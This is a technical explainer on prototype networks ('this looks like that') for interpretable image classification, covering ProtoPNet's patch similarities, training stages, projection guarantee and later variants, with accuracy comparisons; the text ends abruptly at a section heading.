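# Explaining image classifiers by showing similar training patches, and why the method does not carry over to every network and domain

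## What does it mean to explain a classifier by showing training patches?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a person cannot read the reason for a decision from the millions of learned numbers inside them. A prototype network is a neural network that does provide a readable reason. It scores each class by comparing regions of the new image with stored reference examples, called prototypes, and a person can view each prototype as a small patch of a training photograph. People usually summarize this kind of explanation as "this looks like that".

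*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the design on which many later prototype networks build. In one example, ProtoPNet compares a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow with a prototype of that species' head and gives a similarity score of 3.954. For a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, another species, the best match anywhere in the photograph scores only 1.447. To explain the answer "clay-coloured sparrow", ProtoPNet shows the bird's head with a box around it, the matching head from a training photograph, and their similarity score. The network computes its answer from a weighted sum of these same scores.

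### From pixels to a class score

Like an ordinary classifier, ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, which is everything before the final classification layers. The backbone turns the image into a feature map, a grid of positions with a vector of numbers at each. ProtoPNet's bird images are 224 by 224 pixels and the grid is 7 by 7, so each position corresponds roughly to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The vector at one position is called a latent patch, and it represents a region of the image. A channel is a single coordinate of these vectors, read across the whole grid. ProtoPNet's feature maps have 128, 256 or 512 channels.

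ProtoPNet's backbones are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the image, so their output roughly preserves the image's spatial layout. Vision transformers, a newer kind of backbone, split the image into tokens and update each token using information from all the others.

After the backbone comes the classification head. Write Z[h, w, k] for the number at row h and column w of channel k, on a grid with H rows and W columns. A standard head first averages each channel over the grid, a step known as average pooling:

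v_k = (1/HW) · Σ_{h,w} Z[h, w, k]

It then computes one score for each class c, the logit, as a weighted sum of those averages:

logit_c = Σ_k A_{ck} · v_k

Training sets the weights A, and a final softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The channels need not mean anything to a person, and each logit mixes all of them. A prototype network changes the head so that the logits depend on similarities to prototypes.

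### A heat map, a whole image or a pair of patches

The most familiar way to explain an ordinary classifier is a heat map that marks the regions on which the decision depended. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed for convolutional networks, makes one as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to the feature map, that is, how much the logit would change with a small change in each number.
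2. Average the gradients over the grid, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Add up the channels with those weights, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the resulting grid over the photograph.

The method needs no retraining or changes to the network. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. With the standard head above, the channel weights are the class's row of A, up to a constant factor. The map therefore shows exactly how much each grid position adds to the logit, with negative amounts left out.

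A heat map doesn't show what the network found in the region it highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that their coarse map locates the cat without making clear why the network calls it a tiger cat, and they combine it with a finer, pixel-level method to bring out the stripes. The problem is greater for birds, because heat maps for a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow may well both highlight the head.

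A classifier could instead show the most similar training photograph as a whole. That gives the viewer a real case to compare, but doesn't show which part matters, because two photographs can be alike in the species, the posture or the branch. A matched pair of patches narrows this down by locating the similarity in both images. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier interpretable networks could highlight the wing or the head, but could not show a known example that it resembled.

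### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is applied to a model that was not trained to produce explanations. The sparrow's similarity scores are a built-in explanation, because the model uses them to reach its decision. The distinction matters for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for built-in explanations wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, parole or medicine. Rudin describes a post-hoc explanation as usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, for example, is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the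 user cannot tell which ones.

Matching a model's predictions is not enough to explain them either. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she worked with. An imitation that used race could give nearly the same predictions, but a defendant who relied on it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that race was the reason.

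For images, she makes a different complaint. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. Papers usually show only the map for the correct class, she notes, and this gives readers confidence that the map does not justify. The cat-and-dog example does not answer this complaint, because each class in that image has its own object for the map to highlight.

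Of the two objections, incompleteness is the stronger one against heat maps. The claim that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong applies to a separate model that imitates the classifier, but a heat map can show exactly where the evidence lies and still leave out nearly everything else. Heat maps can still be useful. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the equipment used rather than the disease, and she grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

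She offers prototype networks as evidence that computer vision models can be both accurate and interpretable, since the early ones came close to the accuracy of the networks they were derived from. She concedes that they were harder to train. She also suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule applies only where an interpretable model exists for the task, so it matters a great deal how widely prototype networks can be used beyond the problems they were first built for.

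### Explaining by example before ProtoPNet

Case-based reasoning, the older tradition behind these networks, solves a new problem by finding a solved one that resembles it. It was inspired by studies of people, such as experienced fire officers, who match a new situation to typical cases in which they know what works. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) brought the idea into statistical machine learning. Its model sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is one actual observation, and by the few features of that prototype that matter. In a collection of recipes, it found a chili cluster whose prototype was a recipe named "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important features were beer, chili powder and tomato.

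Marking the relevant features of an example shows which similarities matter, since a whole example may also differ in ways that don't. Kim and colleagues note that someone who shares our taste in horror films is a good guide to horror films, regardless of their taste in cartoons.

They also tested whether examples help. Twenty-four people each assigned 16 recipes, described only by their ingredients, to clusters. They were right 85.9% of the time when they saw a prototype recipe for each cluster, and 71.3% of the time when they saw a list of the cluster's top ingredients from a standard topic model. The participants expressed no preference between the two, so they seem not to have noticed that the prototypes helped them more. The experiment showed only the prototype's ingredients, without marking the important features, so it is evidence for using whole examples as explanations but did not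 test using parts of them.

The Bayesian Case Model needs features supplied in advance. For handwritten digits, these were 256 pixel values, which works when every digit is centered in a small frame but not when a bird's head may be anywhere in the image. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) let a neural network learn the features. An encoder compresses a digit image of 784 pixels into a vector of 40 numbers. The network measures the squared distance from that vector to each of 15 prototype vectors and computes the logits as weighted sums of these distances. A decoder, trained together with the rest of the network, turns each prototype vector back into an image so that people can see it.

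The training objective has four terms. The first penalises wrong classifications, and the second penalises poor reconstructions by the decoder. The third pulls every prototype towards some encoded training image, so that the decoded prototype resembles a real image. The fourth pulls every encoded training image towards some prototype, so that the prototypes cover the data. When Li and colleagues removed the third term in an experiment on cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images.

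On digits, the readable design was almost as accurate as a comparable ordinary network, scoring 99.22% against 99.23%. On computer-rendered cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle, it scored 93.5% against 94.2%. The car prototypes were also informative, as they all came out in the same average colour, which fits a task where colour is irrelevant.

But these images were small, tidy and easy, as were the clothing images in the third test set. Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier network, reported that its decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, explain that nothing guarantees that a decoded prototype corresponds to a plausible image. ProtoPNet avoids this problem by dropping the decoder, and its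 prototypes represent parts of images instead of whole images. A training step called projection replaces each learned prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image, so the picture that people see is always part of a real photograph.

### Four collections of photographs

Nearly all the evidence about prototype networks comes from a few public datasets. Three of them are fine-grained, meaning their classes are varieties of one kind of thing.

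| Dataset | Classes | Images | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 | 5,994 / 5,794 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 16,185 | 8,144 / 8,041 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 dog breeds | 20,580 | 12,000 / 8,580 |
| ImageNet (standard 1,000-class version) | 1,000 objects, animals and scenes | about 1.33 million | about 1.28 million / 50,000 |

CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, is the main dataset for testing the method and suits it unusually well. Wah, Branson and colleagues point out in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that all its species share the same basic set of parts. Some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, so telling them apart comes down to comparing beak with beak and wing with wing. Most species have only about 60 photographs, split almost evenly between training and testing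 in the version distributed by the software library TensorFlow. Each photograph comes with the locations of 15 body parts and a box around the bird.

The box matters for comparing results because some researchers crop every photograph to it before training, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiments, while others use the full photograph. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, report that an ordinary classifier with the common ResNet-34 backbone reaches 82.4% accuracy on cropped birds and 76.0% on full photographs. A gap of that size can be much larger than the difference between two prototype designs.

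Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet. Most backbones, including ProtoPNet's, are pretrained on ImageNet, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images. The overlap also affects ordinary classifiers with the same backbone, so comparisons with them are more reliable than the absolute figures.

Stanford Cars is a dataset for classifying cars by make, model and year. Krause, Deng and colleagues reported 197 classes in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, but the commonly used version, which TensorFlow also lists, has 196. Cars, like birds, share a set of parts, and a car's parts are rigid.

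Stanford Dogs is messier. In *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues write that dogs of the same breed differ in age, pose and even colour. Some wear clothes, and many appear next to people and in man-made surroundings. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so the overlap with ImageNet that Caltech warns of for some of its bird pictures applies to every picture in Stanford Dogs.

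ImageNet's classes include a hen, a mushroom, a half-track and a thatched roof, and no single list of parts covers them all.

### The claim under test

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) write in *EPIC* that prototype networks need dedicated architectures and specialised training, and "perform well only on specific datasets". A year earlier, Struski and colleagues described ProtoPNet and its relatives as limited to fine-grained tasks and to particular architectures such as convolutional networks. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent criticisms would be, because Struski and Tabor co-wrote both papers and each paper offers its own remedy. InfoDisent trains a new head on a frozen backbone, while EPIC rewrites the last layer of a trained network without changing its predictions.

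The claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that patch explanations need their own architecture and training procedure, so nobody can add them to a classifier already in use. Chen and colleagues give a principled reason to believe this. If someone searches a trained network for the patches that most strongly activate one of its filters and calls them prototypes, those prototypes play no part in the computation, and explanations based on them are not always faithful.

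The other part is about the data, and the initial evidence for it is thin. Struski and colleagues compare InfoDisent on ImageNet only with ordinary classifiers because, they say, existing prototype networks did not perform well there and so have no published results. The missing results could mean that these networks fail on ImageNet, or that there have been no serious attempts to use them there. Even a measured failure would be hard to attribute to one cause, because ImageNet differs from the bird photographs in several ways at once. It has five times as many classes and over two hundred times as many training images, and its classes have no common set of parts.

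## How does ProtoPNet reach a decision by comparing patches?

Whether someone can add patch explanations to an existing classifier depends on how ProtoPNet differs from an ordinary network, starting with the backbone. Chen and colleagues take the convolutional layers of a standard network pretrained on ImageNet and attach two small layers, which recombine the channels at each grid position without mixing positions. The second layer ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so all the numbers in the 49 latent patches of the 7 by 7 grid fall in that range.

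A prototype is a list of numbers the same length as a latent patch. Each prototype belongs to only one class, and ProtoPNet has ten per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. The designer sets the number per class before training, and the network learns the prototypes' values during training.

### From distances to class scores

For every prototype p and every latent patch z, the network computes a squared distance, where k runs over the channels:

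d² = Σ_k (z_k − p_k)²

That makes 98,000 distances for a single photograph. The network then turns each distance into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Taking ε as 0.0001 for illustration, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity s |
|---|---|
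| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Similarity rises as the distance shrinks, and a tenfold reduction adds more when the distance is already small. Reducing the squared distance from 10 to 1 adds 0.6 to the score, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2. One very close match can therefore outweigh several loose ones. In the sparrow example, the clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.02. The Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.31, roughly sixteen times as large.

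Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per grid position, and the network keeps only the largest as that prototype's score. Average pooling in an ordinary head instead lets every position contribute. ProtoPNet's score doesn't depend on where in the picture the match lies, and a second wing that matches equally well doesn't raise it.

The classification head then computes the logit of each class c as a weighted sum of the prototype scores, with no constant added:

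logit_c = Σ_j w_cj · s_j

Here s_j is the best similarity for prototype j, and w_cj is the weight that connects this prototype to class c.

Because ε is smaller than 1, a similarity can never be negative. Every prototype also has a best match somewhere in the image, even if the match is poor, so even a clearly wrong class collects some points. In Chen and colleagues' diagram of the network, the photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow gets a logit of 27.895 for its own species and about 5 for the black-footed albatross, a large seabird. Ten prototypes with weights near 1 and an average similarity of 0.5 would be enough to produce a logit of 5. A logit means little on its own, so an explanation has to show at least one rival class for comparison.

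### Adding up the evidence for a woodpecker

Chen and colleagues work through one decision in detail, using a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They compare the evidence for that species with the evidence for the red-cockaded woodpecker, and show the three prototypes that contribute most for each.

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
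| Red-bellied | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total for all prototypes** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total for all prototypes** | | | **16.886** |

The prototype that scores 6.499 is a red-bellied woodpecker's head, and it best matches the bird's head in the photograph. The next prototype, which scores 4.392, is a wing and matches the bird's wing. Both matches are very close. With the same illustrative ε, a similarity of 6.499 means a squared distance of about 0.0014. If that distance is spread evenly over 128 channels, each channel differs by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

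The weights hardly affect the outcome. All six lie between 1.04 and 1.18, so the red-bellied woodpecker wins because its prototypes match better. If every weight were 1, its three printed prototypes would still lead by 14.781 to 6.522.

The printed rows are only part of the explanation. They account for 16.929 of the red-bellied woodpecker's 32.736 points (52%) and 41% of the red-cockaded woodpecker's total. Almost all the remaining points come from the other seven prototypes of each species. Checking the decision requires going through twenty matched pairs for these two species alone, and the other 198 species have their own scores.

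Anyone can check the multiplication and addition in such a table, and in this sense the explanation is built in. The similarity scores are harder to check. A person can agree that the two heads look alike, but the network computed 6.499 from lists of numbers that a person cannot read. People also supply the names of the parts. ProtoPNet trains on photographs labelled only with the species, so nothing in the training identifies a prototype as a head or a wing.

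### Training in three stages

An optimiser trains an ordinary classifier in a single stage, adjusting all the weights together to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages and add two further penalties.

**Joint training.** In this stage the optimiser adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the weights of the classification head stay fixed. It minimises the average cross-entropy plus λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the cluster cost and the separation cost:

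Clst = (1/n) · Σ_i min_{p in class y_i} min_z ‖z − p‖²

Sep = −(1/n) · Σ_i min_{p not in class y_i} min_z ‖z − p‖²

The sums run over the n training images. For image i, y_i is the correct class, z ranges over the image's latent patches, and ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance defined earlier.

The cluster cost is low when every training image has at least one latent patch close to a prototype of its own class, so the patches of sky and branches in a bird photograph can stay far from every prototype. The separation cost has a minus sign, so reducing it increases the distance between the closest pair of a latent patch and a wrong-class prototype in each image. Without this cost, a prototype could come to represent a feature that many species share, such as a plain dark eye, which would be poor evidence for any one of them.

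Both loss terms train the backbone as well as the prototypes, so the features of patches important for the same class move closer together and those of different classes move apart. An ordinary network has no such terms, and nothing in its training makes the distance between two latent patches meaningful. This arrangement of the features would be the hardest part of ProtoPNet to add to a finished classifier without retraining it.

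The loss terms must be balanced carefully. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, describes prototype networks as difficult to train because they are so sensitive to settings of this kind. In their *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need* (2026), they search for good values around a cluster weight about ten times the separation weight.

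The fixed weights of the classification head are 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Chen and colleagues explain the negative value as a deterrent: if a patch of a sparrow photograph lies close to an albatross prototype, the sparrow's logit goes down and the cross-entropy goes up. A little algebra shows that the negative weights add less than this suggests. Write S_c for the summed similarities of class c's own prototypes and S for the sum over all 2,000. Then

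logit_c = S_c − 0.5 · (S − S_c) = 1.5 · S_c − 0.5 · S

The last term is the same for every class, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. So during this stage the network gives exactly the same probabilities as it would with weights of 1.5 and 0. The deterrent works with either pair of weights, because a close albatross prototype raises the albatross logit.

Holding the weights fixed matters more than the exact negative value. If the optimiser could change them at this stage, a prototype assigned to the sparrow might become mainly evidence for the albatross, and its label would be misleading. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, also say that these starting weights make the prototypes specific to their classes.

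After joint training, a prototype may not correspond to any real image, so projection moves it onto the nearest latent training patch from its own class. With about 30 training photographs per species and 49 positions in each, every prototype has roughly 1,470 candidates. In the *ProtoPNet* code released with the paper, Chen, Li and colleagues train on altered copies of the photographs but project only onto the originals, so that people see an unaltered picture.

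Projection, which has no counterpart in an ordinary network, justifies showing a training patch as the explanation, because afterwards the distance to the prototype is exactly the distance to that patch. Without projection, the network would compare the new image with a prototype that is only close to the patch shown to people.

Projection makes prototypes identical if they have the same nearest patch. Moffett and colleagues report in their appendix how often this happens. Among the most accurate tenth of their ProtoPNet models for birds, using squared distance and full photographs, between 63% and 82% of the original prototypes remained distinct, depending on the backbone. Ten is therefore the maximum number of distinct prototypes per class. Identical prototypes always have the same similarity score, so the explanation repeats the same comparison in separate rows.

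**Refitting the head.** In the last stage the backbone and prototypes stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts only the weights of the classification head. It minimises

average cross-entropy + λ · Σ_c Σ_{j not in class c} |w_cj|

The added term penalises any weight between a prototype and a class it does not belong to. The bird model has 398,000 such weights, and the penalty pulls them from −0.5 towards zero. The 2,000 weights between prototypes and their own classes are not penalised, and the six printed for the woodpeckers ended up slightly above 1. Since nothing else changes, the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

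The refit is meant to remove negative reasoning. People find "this is a woodpecker because its head looks like that woodpecker's head" easier to follow than "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a gull". The refit also makes the short explanation more nearly complete, because a class's own prototypes then supply almost all of its logit. The other 1,990 weights are close to zero but not necessarily zero, so their effects can add up. If each weight were −0.001 and the average similarity were 0.5, together they would lower the logit by about one point.

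Fitting a new head on frozen features is also routine with ordinary networks. This makes it the easiest of the three stages to carry over to a classifier already in use, provided that the classifier's features are suitable for comparison.

The stages can repeat. In the schedule that Moffett and colleagues describe, training starts with a warm-up that changes only the added layers and the prototypes, so that randomly initialised parts do not disturb the pretrained backbone. Joint training and the first projection follow. Training then cycles through refitting the head, joint training and projection until the results settle, and ends by refitting the head.

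Some prototypes still represent background. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to a good prototype usually show the same thing and come from the same class. For one prototype they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. When the nearest patches come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually represents background, and an optional pruning step deletes it. This rule uses only the class labels, so it would keep a background prototype if the background was typical of one species, as open water might be for a seabird.

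### Can projection change the answer?

Projection changes the prototypes after the network has learned to use them, which could undo some of the training. In outline, Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, it does not change any prediction that was correct and sufficiently confident beforehand.

The exact conditions involve a number δ between 0 and 1, which whoever applies the theorem may choose. For a given test image:

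- The latent patch nearest to each prototype must be the same before and after projection.
- Each prototype may move only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. For the correct class the fraction is √(1+δ) − 1, and for other classes the limit is at least as strict.
- Before projection, every prototype of the correct class must lie within a distance of √(1−δ) of its nearest patch.
- All classes must have the same number of prototypes, m′, with weights of 1 to their own class and 0 to the others.

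Under these conditions, the correct class's logit falls by at most

Δ_max = m′ · log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and no other logit rises by more than the same amount. The prediction is safe if the two highest logits are at least 2Δ_max apart.

With ten prototypes per class, this is a demanding requirement. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) is always greater than 2, so the gap has to exceed 20 · log 2, or about 13.9. A gap of that size means that the softmax gives the winning class about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The choice of δ offers little relief:

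| δ | Allowed movement, correct class | Required gap between top two logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% of the distance | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% of the distance | 16.2 |

The two woodpeckers' scores differ by 15.85 points. That figure comes from the finished network, not from before projection, but it gives a sense of scale. A margin this large would satisfy the requirement at δ = 0.1 but not at δ = 0.5.

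The bound is also loose. As δ approaches zero, the distance the prototypes can move shrinks to zero, and so does any change in the scores, but the formula still gives a maximum loss of 6.9 points. Real losses may therefore be much smaller than the bound, and a prediction may still stay the same even if its score gap is smaller than the theorem requires.

The theorem assumes weights of 1 and 0, but the network has weights of 1 and −0.5 when projection first takes place. By the algebra above, both sets of weights rank the classes identically, so the guarantee still holds. However, the −0.5 weights make every gap 1.5 times as large, which raises the minimum gap to 20.8 in the network's own logits.

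The theorem is best read as explaining why the cluster cost helps. This cost keeps latent patches close to prototypes, so projection moves the prototypes only a short distance. The theorem doesn't establish that projection is harmless in practice. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, report that projection may lower accuracy early in training and that the effect stabilises over time. They had to change their rule for ending training, because the usual rule stops when accuracy no longer improves, and a temporary drop at projection could trigger it too soon. Their rule measures accuracy just before and at each projection, compares both with their best earlier values, and ends training only after three projections in a row without progress on either. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which describes a later prototype network, also says that the changes caused by projection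 may reduce accuracy.

### Cutting out the patch that people see

A prototype is a vector at one position of a 7 by 7 grid, and people need to see a piece of a photograph. ProtoPNet gets from one to the other as follows:

1. Run the training photograph that supplied the prototype through the network, and compute the prototype's similarity at all 49 positions.
2. Enlarge this small map to the size of the photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, specify that the enlargement uses cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the grid points.
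3. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only 5% of the pixels reach or exceed.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all of those pixels, and cut it out.

The same steps produce the box on a new photograph, using that photograph's similarity map. The full map, laid over the photograph, serves as a heat map for that prototype.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels. If they form a compact block, the rectangle around them measures roughly 50 by 50 pixels, which is larger than the 32 by 32 block that corresponds to one grid position. If they lie in two separate places, the rectangle also covers everything in between.

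Because the cut-off is a percentile of the map itself, the highlighted area is about the same size whether the match is excellent or poor. A prototype of a gull's foot would get as clear a box on a photograph of a woodpecker as on one of a gull. Viewers can judge how good the match is only from the similarity score, so an explanation that shows only boxes leaves out essential information.

The box is only for display and does not affect the decision. The network uses the vector at the best-matching grid position, and Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that this vector may depend on pixels from the entire image.

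### Accuracy on cropped birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbones and were trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird. Their 2019 figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
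| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Whether the readable head lowers accuracy depends on the backbone. ProtoPNet is more accurate than the ordinary version with the two VGG networks, the oldest designs in the table, but more than three points less accurate with both ResNets. For ResNet-152, that means about 200 more mistakes on the 5,794 test photographs. With the best backbone for each approach, ProtoPNet reaches 80.2% and an ordinary network 82.3%. On Stanford Cars, Chen and colleagues report a difference of at most 3 points between the two.

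Adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, gave 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images, compared with 78.0%, 79.2% and 80.2% for the individual networks. The combined score for each class is still a weighted sum of similarities, so it can be explained in the same way, but each class now has thirty prototypes instead of ten. A person comparing one species with one rival would have to check sixty pairs of patches and prototypes.

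Chen and colleagues compare the 84.8% with other published results, such as 85.1% for B-CNN, an uninterpretable network that also used the bounding boxes. The comparison shows what a ProtoPNet system can achieve, but it is not like-for-like, because combining networks usually helps ordinary classifiers too, and the table has no entry for three ordinary networks with their logits added together. The single-network figures are better evidence of how much the prototypes themselves reduce accuracy.

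Later work suggests that some of this loss of accuracy came from using squared distance. Willard and colleagues replaced it with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. Networks using cosine similarity tended to be more accurate with all six backbones they tried. The first cosine settings they tested gave higher accuracy than the best squared-distance network their search found. Moffett and colleagues also obtained higher accuracy with cosine similarity in five prototype designs. For ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-161 backbone, accuracy on full photographs rose from 69.2% to 78.6%.

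That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Chen and colleagues had already reached 75.7% with squared distance on the same backbone and full photographs. Moffett and colleagues trained all their networks on a limited computing budget, and acknowledge that the longer original training schedule probably helped the squared-distance version. Cosine similarity therefore helps partly by making training easier, since it takes fewer attempts and less computation to get a good result.

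## How did later designs change what a prototype is?

ProtoPNet's explanations have faults that better training does not remove, and later designs mostly fixed them by changing the prototype itself. Recognising 200 bird species takes up to 2,000 prototypes, because no two species can share one. Each prototype is a single block of the image, so it cannot represent a head and a wing whose relative position changes as the bird turns. A single training patch also does not show whether its colour, shape or texture made it similar to the image being classified.

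### Fewer prototypes, shared between species

Many species have a pale belly, but ProtoPNet needs a separate prototype for each of them. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, start from a finished ProtoPNet and merge prototypes that behave alike. Distance is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes the features of different classes apart even when they look the same to people. ProtoPShare instead compares the scores of two prototypes p and q over all training images x:

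similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ_x (s_p(x) − s_q(x))²

Here s_p(x) is the highest similarity between prototype p and any latent patch of image x. Two prototypes count as similar if their scores are close across images. Merging them deletes one, and the deleted prototype's class then uses the other, which takes over the deleted prototype's weights. In one case, eighteen prototypes from seventeen classes merged into one that represents a belly brighter than the wings.

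After each round of merging, only the classification head needs refitting. With a ResNet-34 backbone and 400 remaining prototypes, this gave 74.7% accuracy on birds, against at most 65.9% when Rymarczyk and colleagues also adjusted other layers. Merging still lowers accuracy, since they report 79.5% for the larger ProtoPNet. A ProtoPNet trained from the start with two prototypes per class, also 400 in total, reached 72.6%, only about two points below the merged model.

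*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) proposes ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether the image contains one prototype. If d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest latent patch, the image goes right with probability e^(−d) and otherwise left. During training, every image therefore reaches every leaf of the tree with some probability. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf. ProtoTree trains with cross-entropy alone and needs no cluster or separation cost.

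A bird tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes. Pruning branches whose leaves barely favour any class reduces this to about 202. After training, the tree can send each image down a single path, going right whenever the probability exceeds one half, or equivalently when the distance is below about 0.69. This path gives the same answer as the full tree for 98.7% of test images and checks 8.3 prototypes on average, so a person can follow the whole decision. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

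In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object that a tree can rely on weak evidence when it classifies by missing features. It might answer "sparrow" because it finds no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, although many other species also lack these features. Their design, ProtoPool, goes back to adding up positive evidence. All the bird species share one pool of 202 prototypes, and each species has ten slots to fill from it. A slot is a list of 202 probabilities, one per prototype, and its score is the average of the prototypes' scores weighted by those probabilities.

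Training has to assign each slot a single prototype, because otherwise the explanation would show a blend. The Gumbel-Softmax function does this by adding random noise to the slot's numbers, dividing them by a "temperature" and applying a softmax. As the temperature falls, nearly all the probability collects on one prototype. A further penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species. When Rymarczyk and colleagues removed both Gumbel-Softmax and the penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 65.1% on birds and from 88.9% to 30.8% on cars.

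ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the grid from its highest similarity. A prototype of sky, which matches almost everywhere, therefore gets a low score. The change hardly affects accuracy, but it makes every score depend on the whole grid, so a box around the best match no longer fully explains the score.

With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPool reaches 80.3% accuracy on birds, slightly more than the 79.5% of a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes, so sharing prototypes need not lower accuracy. ProtoTree's 82.2% is not directly comparable because it comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and ProtoPool also gains five points with that backbone.

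ProtoPool has a smaller pool of prototypes, but its explanation for each species can still have ten rows of evidence. *ProtoSolo* (2025) uses one row per class. Each class has ten prototypes, but only the one with the highest similarity contributes to the logit. Applying this rule to ProtoPNet gave only 72.4% accuracy on birds, so ProtoSolo also puts more information into each prototype. Each one is a 7 by 7 map of a single channel, which records where on the grid a feature appears. The network compares this map with those of all 64 channels in the new image and keeps the best match.

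A match now depends on position, since the same wing in another corner of the photograph produces a different map. Cropping every photograph to the object, as in the ProtoSolo experiments, presumably reduces the problem. ProtoSolo reaches 74.9% accuracy on birds and 89.5% on cars, which is 4.3 points below and 3.4 points above the respective ProtoPNet figures listed in the ProtoSolo paper.

Despite these later designs, in the 2025 paper *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues still described the prototypes of such networks as mostly repetitive.

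### Parts that can move

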